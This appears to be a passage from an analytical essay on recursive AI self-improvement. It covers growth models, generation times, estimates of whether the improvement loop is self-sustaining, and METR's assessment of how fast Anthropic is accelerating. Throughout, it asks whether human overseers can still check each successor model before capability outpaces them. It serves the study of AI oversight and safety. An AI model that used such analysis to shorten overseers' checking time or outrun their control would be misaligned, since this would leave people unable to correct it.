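The equations so far treat improvement as continuous. In reality GPT-6 can't help with research until someone has built it, so progress comes in rounds. Let $A_n$ be capability after $n$ rounds, $\Delta A_n$ the gain from the next round, and $T_n$ the generation time of round $n$. Ord proves that capability can run to infinity in a finite time only if both of these conditions hold:

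$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}T_n \text{ is finite}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\Delta A_n=\infty.$$

The first condition means that infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite period. The second means that the total gains must have no finite limit.

Suppose each round of self-improvement takes a month and squares the system's capability. A system that starts at 10 reaches 100 after one month, 10,000 after two, and a number with 4,097 digits after a year. Its capability is still finite, because only 12 rounds fit into a year. Now suppose each round adds just one point, but the first round takes half a year, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. Infinitely many rounds fit into a year, so capability grows without limit within that year.

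Generation time must also shrink fast enough for a singularity to occur. If rounds take 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the total is two years.

In the first equation, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity, but when progress comes in rounds, growth can easily be faster than exponential without one. Ord thinks an explosion without a singularity is more likely, because it seems highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero.

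### Solomonoff's doublings

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in 1985. Computers had been doubling in speed at regular intervals. Suppose that AI running on those computers takes over the work of making them faster. Each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the AI researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, then all of them together take

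$$2+1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\cdots=4\text{ years}.$$

But a chip factory needs some minimum time to make a new generation of chips, however fast its designers think. The table shows what happens if no doubling can take less than three months:

| Doubling | Time without a floor | Years elapsed | Time with a floor | Years elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 | 2 years | 2 |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 | 1 year | 3 |
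| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 | 6 months | 3.5 |
| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 | 3 months | 3.75 |
| 5th | 6.5 weeks | 3.875 | 3 months | 4 |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 3.996 | 3 months | 5.25 |

With the floor, growth speeds up for three and a half years and then settles at four doublings, or a sixteenfold increase, per year. That is much faster than the one doubling every two years that the computer industry began with, but not far above the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that *From AGI to ASI* estimates for AI today.

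Ord thinks a real explosion might follow a similar course. Growth would start at the pace human researchers can manage, then speed up as AI shortened each round. Once rounds could get no shorter, growth would continue at a steady but much higher rate. It would then level off at some ceiling, which could be far below the highest possible intelligence. For example, neural networks might have a lower limit than some other kind of AI, or the available training data might lack the information needed for certain skills.

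### What a minimum generation time means for bootstrapping

Like a long training run, a minimum generation time guarantees overseers some time at each step but does not limit the capability gap between one system and the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rise with computing power, which works out at about 4.5 points per doubling. Suppose overseers have three months between generations. If a company's effective compute doubles once in that time, each system scores about 4.5 points higher than its predecessor. If AI researchers become so productive that it doubles ten times, the gap is about 45 points, assuming the same relationship still holds.

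Without a minimum, the gap can stay the same while overseers get less time. In Solomonoff's example, every step is a single doubling, so the gap stays at 4.5 points if the company trains each new system with all the extra computing power. But overseers have less than a day and a half by the tenth doubling.

A ceiling on capability helps only if growth levels off while people and trusted AI can still follow the newest system. They then have as long as they need to study it. If growth levels off 100 points later, they have just as much time, but the systems may already be too capable for them to check or stop.

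### People, computing power and data

AI may never do all the research, although the simple models assume it will. Suppose all the tasks are essential, and AI does half of them instantly while people do the rest. Even if the researchers who used to do the automated half helped with the remaining tasks, research would go at most twice as fast. If AI did 90% of the tasks, the limit would be tenfold. These limits are higher if some tasks can partly make up for others, as when a laboratory runs more experiments instead of choosing them more carefully. With the degree of substitution that Tadepalli assumes, automating half of the tasks could make research up to six times as fast.

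Progress might also come in spurts. Suppose that training a model has two stages, each using half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if that stage no longer needed any computing power, the whole process would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be more useful where people can easily measure success, so rapid progress from improving some parts of the work could stall once the other parts use most of the resources.

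In a METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors, who cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% speedup, kept finding improvements for longer. The agents' results came from a single run, so they are weak evidence about agents in general.

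As with safety research, a shortage of chips for experiments could limit what extra AI researchers achieve. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power for final training runs in 2024 and the rest mostly for experiments. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips could run more experiments and finish each training run sooner. Whether this would be enough depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from past data, but their results were inconclusive.

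There is also some evidence that new algorithms work best in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic progress has been about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of leading models and only 1.5-fold at small scale. If the best new ideas require larger training runs, an AI with a fixed supply of chips would eventually find improvements it couldn't use. But researchers may have found algorithms for large training runs because they expected to have more chips every year, and an AI with a fixed supply could look for algorithms that suit the chips it has.

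Higher revenue could pay for more chips, which would weaken this limit. But adding chips would take longer than improving software, and local opposition can hinder data center construction. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 US data center projects were canceled in the first three months of 2026 after local pushback.

Researchers disagree about whether data is a serious limit. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of the progress credited to algorithms has come from better data. Some of these gains, such as those from filtering out bad text, may not be repeated, although AI could help create new training tasks. Ord points out that even unlimited computing power might not help much in fields where no program can judge how good an answer is.

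If so, AI might accelerate in coding and mathematics while improving only slowly at the hard-to-check judgments that alignment research requires.

### Fast growth and self-amplifying growth

Progress can be fast without being self-sustaining. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares AI progress with the spread of a disease, where an outbreak grows if each patient infects more than one other person on average. The corresponding number for AI is

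$$R=\frac{\chi a}{\sigma}.$$

Here $a$ is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, $\chi$ is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing, approval and the rest of development, and $\sigma$ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds if $R$ is above 1, but its effect dies away if $R$ is below 1.

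In the basic model, more chips and more human researchers speed up progress without changing $R$. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving faster therefore isn't enough to tell whether AI's own contribution or something else caused the change. Conversely, $R$ can rise above 1 before anyone notices progress speeding up.

Even when $R$ is above 1, the length of a development cycle limits how fast AI can improve, because an improvement can't help with the next round until it is part of a working system. Even with unlimited research effort, the extra gain can grow by a factor of at most $R$ per cycle. If $R$ is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the extra gain grows by a factor of at most 2.25 in a year. Burtsev also shows that the process can stop amplifying as research gets harder, until a new kind of AI creates more room for improvement.

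Several companies together can produce self-amplifying improvement even if none could alone. Suppose an improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 times as much further improvement at that company and 0.4 times as much at the other, which copies the idea. Each improvement then leads to 1.1 times as much further improvement in total, so progress accelerates. Measuring each company separately would miss this, because 0.7 is below 1.

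Bootstrapping depends on whether checking can keep up with capability growth. Under the earlier limit of 24 points a year, overseers could manage even a self-amplifying process while its growth stayed below that rate, but they could not keep up with steady growth of 30 points a year.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure whether current AI could produce self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stop growing. In simplified notation, their condition is

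$$q\times m\times p>1.$$

The return to research, $q$, is the ratio that Eth and Davidson use. The quantity $m$ is the number of ECI points AI gains per unit of proportional growth in efficiency, and $p$ is the proportional rise in research productivity from one extra ECI point.

They set $q$ at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put $m$ at about 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points. The condition then holds if $p$ is at least 0.15, meaning that each ECI point must make research at least 15% more productive. That would eventually raise efficiency by 15%, which would add about one more ECI point, and so on.

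Their rough estimate of the actual effect is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In the report accompanying a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise in productivity over 16 points is about 9% per point, since $1.09^{16}\approx4$.

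At 9%, one extra point leads to about 0.59 more points, then 0.34, then 0.2, and so on. Including the first point, these add up to about 2.4. AI then contributes a lot to its own progress, but the loop would not keep speeding up without more researchers or chips.

This estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, and making engineers faster doesn't speed up the parts of research that depend on chips. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive, a gain of about 2% to 4% per point over 16 points.

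The effect is also probably increasing. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points may not show this increase. If the entire fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have raised productivity by 19%, which is above the threshold.

The threshold depends on uncertain numbers. One estimate of algorithmic progress is tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, $q$ rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the 9% estimate would be enough to pass it. But if research effort grows ninefold a year because companies run many more AI researchers, and algorithmic efficiency only triples, $q$ is 0.5 and the threshold rises to about 31%.

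### Naam's more skeptical estimate

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, less than a doubling would be enough. Much of the difference could come from differing estimates of how useful AI is to researchers. With METR's survey results, Cunningham and colleagues' condition implies that the loop is about three to seven times too weak, which overlaps with Naam's range.

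Naam argues that benchmarks make AI look far better at research than it is. On OpenAI's internal research tasks, the company's models had an 80% success rate without human help only when the task would take a person about 15 minutes. On METR's benchmark tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had the same success rate when the task would take a person three hours. Naam acknowledges that the tasks are different, but thinks the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. He expects AI to improve itself without human help at some point, but doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

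### Separate conditions for capability and efficiency

In the Jones model, enough weak researchers can do the work of any strong one. Tadepalli, an economist at GovAI, finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates AI's capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do, from its efficiency, meaning how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

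Self-sustaining acceleration requires both AI capability and efficiency to grow fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit the overall pace of research. If only capability improves, a company that can afford to run 1,000 AI researchers has more tasks to give them but no more researchers, so each task gets less attention.

Tadepalli estimates a return for each, and both returns must be above 1:

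$$r_E=\frac{g_E}{g_R}\qquad\text{and}\qquad r_C=\frac{\kappa\, s\, g_H}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}.$$

The growth rates are continuous yearly rates, so a rate of 0.69 means doubling every year:

- $g_E=0.92$ is the growth rate of efficiency, or how quickly AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance.
- $g_R=0.86$ is the growth rate of the number of researchers.
- $g_H=1.93$ is the growth rate of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes half the time.
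- $s=0.46$ is the share of the growth in time horizon that comes from better software rather than more computing power.
- $\kappa=1.31$ describes how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer.
- $\sigma=0.61$ measures how well one research task can make up for another. (It is unrelated to Burtsev's $\sigma$.)

The central estimates of the return, 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, meet both conditions, though efficiency only barely does. When Tadepalli varied the inputs at random within their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. Those ranges reflect disagreement among published estimates, and the data are mostly about the past, so 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The finding that efficiency has the lower return is more robust, since it held in 80% of the simulations.

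The capability condition could fail if METR's tasks are a poor guide to real research. At the central values, the condition holds if the time horizon doubles in about 15 months or less. The horizon on METR's tasks has doubled about every four months since 2023. But Naam reports that OpenAI's models did about as well on the company's internal research tasks in July 2026 as their average for January through July. That could mean the horizon on real research is growing far more slowly, although staff may have given better models harder work.

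Tadepalli suggests that policymakers who want to prevent an explosion should focus on efficiency. At the central estimate, lowering the return by about 6% would be enough. However, bootstrapping relies on cheaper AI labor for checking, so limiting efficiency could also slow safety work.

### Which inputs are guesses

The calibrations rest on evidence of very different quality:

| Input | Value used | Basis |
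|---|---|---|
| ECI points gained from more computing power | 6.5 points per unit of growth | measured across many models |
| ECI points gained from better algorithms | the same 6.5 points | assumes that better algorithms and more computing power have the same effect |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | about 3-fold a year | several estimates that disagree widely, with little data on training since 2024 |
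| Growth in research effort | about 3-fold a year | partly a guess, because companies don't publish how they divide their research spending |
| Rise in research productivity per ECI point | about 9% | mostly a guess, based on engineers' estimates of their own productivity |
| How well one research task can replace another | 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83 | an assumption from economic models |

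Tadepalli calculates that knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. But these figures cover only the uncertainty within the model. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, and it doesn't consider full automation or AI that is better than any human at choosing what to research.

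Better data would not settle the question completely. Ord shows that researchers can't tell from a limited period whether growth will run away, because that depends on returns at capability levels nobody has reached. For example, monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% looks explosive, but it would never produce a singularity if the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month.

Some measures can also become infinite without anything dramatic happening. An AI that stops making mistakes on a set of routine tasks has an infinite average time between mistakes, though it may be no better at anything else. Ord warns that METR's time horizon has a similar weakness, since an infinite horizon would mean only that the AI is perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the benchmark.

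A company can measure the capability gap and the time between its own generations without knowing $r$, $q$ or $R$. From these measurements, the company could judge whether checking is keeping up now, but not whether it still will be a few generations later.

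## Evidence on how fast AI is now improving itself

In 2026, Anthropic let staff from the nonprofit METR examine some of its internal records of how fast its models were improving. They were at the company from August 12 to October 29 and published their assessment on November 5. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from using AI in research.

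That finding is about the rate of growth, but the capability gap between one system and the next also depends on generation time, for which there is much less evidence.

### METR's access and Anthropic's redactions

The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR accepted no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free, mostly to analyze data.

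METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, and figures on headcount, spending on AI agents and the computing power used for training. They also held about 15 interviews. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that they neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, so most of the evidence that METR found most informative is missing. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster.

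That worry is reasonable for anyone who wants slower growth, but it means the claim about AI's share of the speed-up rests mainly on METR's judgment. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on that judgment more than it should, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine the removed evidence.

### Twice as fast, with a wide margin

The public part of the case relies mostly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. LessWrong user dprkay puts the recent trend at 29 points a year (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026), which, given METR's ratio, implies about 15 points a year before the change.

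The estimate depends on the method:

| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's own figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

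The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any change, to 2.9. Most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

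Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, highlights the lower figure of 1.4, which METR gets when it includes models from other developers. METR suggests that the figures may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR's staff did not all agree on the overall answer, but most of those who worked on the project settled on about two, based partly on the evidence that Anthropic removed.

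Estimates of the speed-up depend heavily on whether they include unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card published with Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. From the public models alone, someone could argue that Anthropic's scores took one step up when Claude Mythos Preview arrived and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

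A one-time jump in capability would affect bootstrapping differently from a lasting increase in the growth rate. Suppose capability normally grows 15 points a year, and one model gains an extra eight points at once. Growth that year is 23 points, about 1.5 times the normal rate, and then returns to 15. Overseers face one unusually large gap between model generations, and later gaps are the usual size. If the growth rate has instead risen to 29 points a year, every later gap is almost twice as large as before unless generations get shorter.

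dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways to compare these possibilities. A step at Mythos Preview fits the scores quite well if the pace also rose afterwards, to about 1.6 times its earlier rate. dprkay's current guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. The errors are large enough that the change could also be noise.

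AECI also consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate might be too high, along with the possibility that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. The estimate might also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen further and AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' practical effects.

The reliance on easily checked tasks is the most serious of these limitations for bootstrapping, because a company could double its pace on AECI without getting any faster at judging whether a successor is safe.

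### Whether AI caused the speed-up

METR is confident that training compute does not explain why scores are rising faster than before, because Anthropic's use of compute grows every year but that growth has not sped up. METR tentatively estimates that AI is now responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the scores' growth has gone from 15 to 29 points a year, AI would account for about 11 of the extra 14 points, and growth without AI's help would be about 18 points a year.

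This figure is a subjective judgment, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, and one considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation that readers can't evaluate, because it appears in the published version only as "redacted non-AI factor".

The history of the whole industry also provides a rival explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before they answer. The blogger nostalgebraist uses this history in a reply to METR in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short posts that began that year.

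The best ECI score in the industry began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. nostalgebraist points out that this was a change at OpenAI, whose models led the industry at the time. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when they also began rising about twice as fast. On this view, Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning models a year later. Nobody attributes OpenAI's speedup to AI agents, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

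Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* (recursive self-improvement) presents METR's argument that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but none of them can explain why it has lasted. OpenAI's record weakens this argument. After its pace increased in 2024, its scores kept rising along a roughly straight line, so one good training method can apparently raise a company's pace for a long time.

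METR partly accepts the rival explanation. It thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, but claims that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Most of its reasons for this claim are redacted, so outsiders have little basis for choosing between 80% and, say, 40%.

More data could help show whether a training method or AI assistance caused the change. Scores should keep rising at the new rate if the cause was a training method, whereas the rate itself should keep increasing as the assistants improve if the cause was AI assistance. Anthropic could also run an experiment in which some teams use only an older model for a few months, though a company competing with others might not want to slow down.

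The industry has not shown a second acceleration. In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the ECI frontier had risen 14 points a year since September 2024. This is consistent with METR's result, because a company that starts behind can improve much faster than the frontier while it catches up. ECI scores for public models also leave out what companies are using internally.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam agrees that catching up explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR rules out only faster growth in training compute as an explanation, and a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

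### Faster researchers and faster progress

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR does. In informal polls on Slack, where they voted with emoji, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. That was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier risk report, it had already criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey. METR (2026) objected to the sample size and how the questions were framed, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

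But Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why researchers could be far more than twice as productive even if models improve only twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Better software and more training compute both contribute to progress. If each normally contributes half, and the growth of training compute stays the same, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total:

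$$\tfrac12\times 3+\tfrac12\times 1=2.$$

Improving software takes labor, but it also takes chips for experiments. In a simple model where labor and chips are equally important, progress is proportional to the square root of each:

$$\text{software progress}\propto\sqrt{\text{labor}\times\text{experiment chips}}.$$

A company would need nine times as much labor to triple software progress without more chips, though Cotra gives a range of four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase needed today would be higher, perhaps about tenfold. Cotra compares this to a researcher experiencing ten days for every calendar day.

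The match with the staff polls is weaker evidence than it seems, because the result depends on the assumptions. If labor counted for two-thirds instead of half, tripling software progress would take only about five times as much labor. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the whole speed-up. But it shows that a twelvefold gain in personal productivity and a doubling of progress could both be real.

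Code output also suggests that researchers are working faster. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone would make researchers more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good as the old code and no more verbose. Others at METR, where Kwa works, disagree with the analysis.

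In September 2026, Anthropic also published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, but Anthropic's own models made the ratings. If AI did that 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. For research labor to become ten times as productive, the other 74% would also have to go more than seven times as fast.

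Most of a large speed-up would therefore have to come from AI helping with work that people still lead. That fits what Anthropic's staff told METR. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try many more. McCandlish summarizes METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. But the staff also described early signs of more independent work by AI in some parts of training.

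While people lead most of the work, they see much of what goes into a successor and can object before it is finished. They could lose that opportunity, even if the pace stayed the same, if AI started leading the other 74% of the work instead of helping with it.

### Anthropic's threshold for a doubling

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra describes it, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

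In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But according to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

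Anthropic's later statements differ from one another. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi), reports that in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, published in September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times but did not claim a doubling. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic stated that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold.

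Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the last two statements can both be true. The card is about one released model, while the filing is about what Anthropic expects from future models and its overall rate of progress.

For bootstrapping, it is better to base decisions on the models a developer expects to build than to wait for finished ones. If Anthropic waited until a finished model had clearly doubled the pace of research, that model would already be helping to build its successor, and staff would have less time to prepare their checks. The drawback is that outsiders can't confirm a forecast about models they have never seen.

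### Time between models

METR's assessment gives a rough indication of the time between model generations. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them one to two months apart, in July, August–September and September–October 2026.

If these were successive generations six weeks apart, growth of 29 points a year would make each about 3.3 points more capable than the last, and overseers would have at most six weeks to check each one.

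There are good reasons to doubt that the models are successive generations. dprkay notices that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share their dates with public models, and infers that each pair consists of two versions of the same pretrained network. The models in each pair are only 1.6 to 1.7 points apart. Model 4 may belong to Anthropic's larger Mythos family, in which case it could be a bigger relative of Model 3 rather than its successor.

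The training runs probably overlapped, too. A model finished in July can't have helped design a training run that started in May. dprkay guesses that better pretraining ideas take three to six months to show up in a finished model, while improvements to later stages of training appear sooner. The true generation time could therefore be several months even if a new model appears every few weeks.

Public releases are an even worse guide to how fast AI is improving itself. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and November 18. They came out about 11 days apart on average, so it is very unlikely that each helped to build the next.

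Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next frontier model until January suggests that the interval is longer for full training runs. If Model 4 is the best system that can help from the beginning, its successor will arrive at least two months plus the training time after Model 4. Fine-tuning or a better harness could still produce a more capable system much sooner.

Companies could easily provide better evidence by publishing, for each model, the date employees could first use it, the dates training started and finished, and which earlier models did substantial work on it. METR already uses the date of internal access to place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Brinsa warns that the time between generations could shrink while outsiders fall further behind what companies are using.

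### Benchmarks and real research tasks

METR's time horizon has also grown faster. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, estimated that the horizon for 50% success had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. But Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so those tasks can't be used to tell whether growth has sped up again since January.

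Forecasters therefore estimate newer models' horizons from their index scores. According to Naam, the horizon for 80% success has doubled with each gain of about five ECI points. At 15 points a year, it would double every four months, and at 30 points a year, every two months if the same relationship still held.

Naam argues that the resulting estimates are far too high for real work. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal tasks. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. OpenAI's figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous instructions, impossible tasks and faulty tools. An estimate from index scores would be nearly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's figure.

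Part of the difference comes from how METR measures task length. It uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for a tenfold speedup would still leave a threefold difference.

If the horizon kept growing at the same rate, a 33-fold difference in level would delay AI by only about 20 months, because it amounts to about five doublings at four months each. The growth rate of the real horizon matters more. Naam's September analysis found little or no improvement. With newer data, he finds that the 80% horizon did grow from June to October, but far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's benchmark implied.

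OpenAI describes its own progress more favorably. In September, it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. This is compatible with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, because the intern works under human direction and doesn't have to succeed 80% of the time. People still had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

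An unreliable system can also be very useful when people can recognize success. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a problem, five independent attempts have about an 83% chance of producing at least one correct solution. A quick test that identifies the correct solution saves a researcher days of work, but if nobody can tell which attempt is right, the extra attempts mostly create more work to check.

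AI could double the pace of progress on benchmarks and still be unreliable at long research tasks on its own. None of the figures from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic separates alignment research from other research, and bootstrapping depends on how fast alignment research is improving.

OpenAI has also proposed a measure that doesn't depend on success at chosen tasks. *AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that the company published how its models' ability to predict text during pretraining has improved over time, and asked other companies to do the same. These data could show whether several companies are speeding up at once, but would miss improvements from later stages of training.

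### Fast and slow forecasts

METR's result was higher than some informed people expected. thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration.

Some forecasters now think recursive self-improvement could be very close. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, founder of the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's figures on AI-led research. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. However, those figures cover only a short period, and the remaining work may be the hardest to automate.

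Naam expects much slower progress, because real tasks are messier than benchmarks. Thezvi says research at Anthropic is speeding up several months earlier than in AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Naam says the scenario overestimates the length of real tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100.

METR saw no significant limits in algorithms, training compute, experiments or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding, because its understanding of the possible limits changed several times during the assessment. dprkay suggests cost could become a limit. At OpenAI, AI use by a researcher at the 90th percentile appears to have doubled between July 10 and August 15, to $7,500 a day at what are probably public prices. Even if OpenAI's real cost is a tenth of that, dprkay thinks there is room for just a few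 more doublings.

A year of progress at twice the old pace is good evidence of a speedup, but weak evidence that progress is self-sustaining, because Anthropic has been adding researchers and chips.

Suppose growth has risen from 15 to 30 points a year. In one forecast, it stays there, and a company gains 30 points in the next 12 months. In the other, the pace doubles again each time the company gains another 15 points, so the first 15 points take six months, the next 15 take three months, and the next 15 take six weeks. Without a minimum generation time, capability would grow without limit within a year.

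After six months, the company has gained 15 points in both cases, so no one can tell from its scores which forecast is right. After nine months, it has gained 22.5 points in the steady case and 30 in the accelerating one. In the accelerating case, the next 15 points take only six more weeks.
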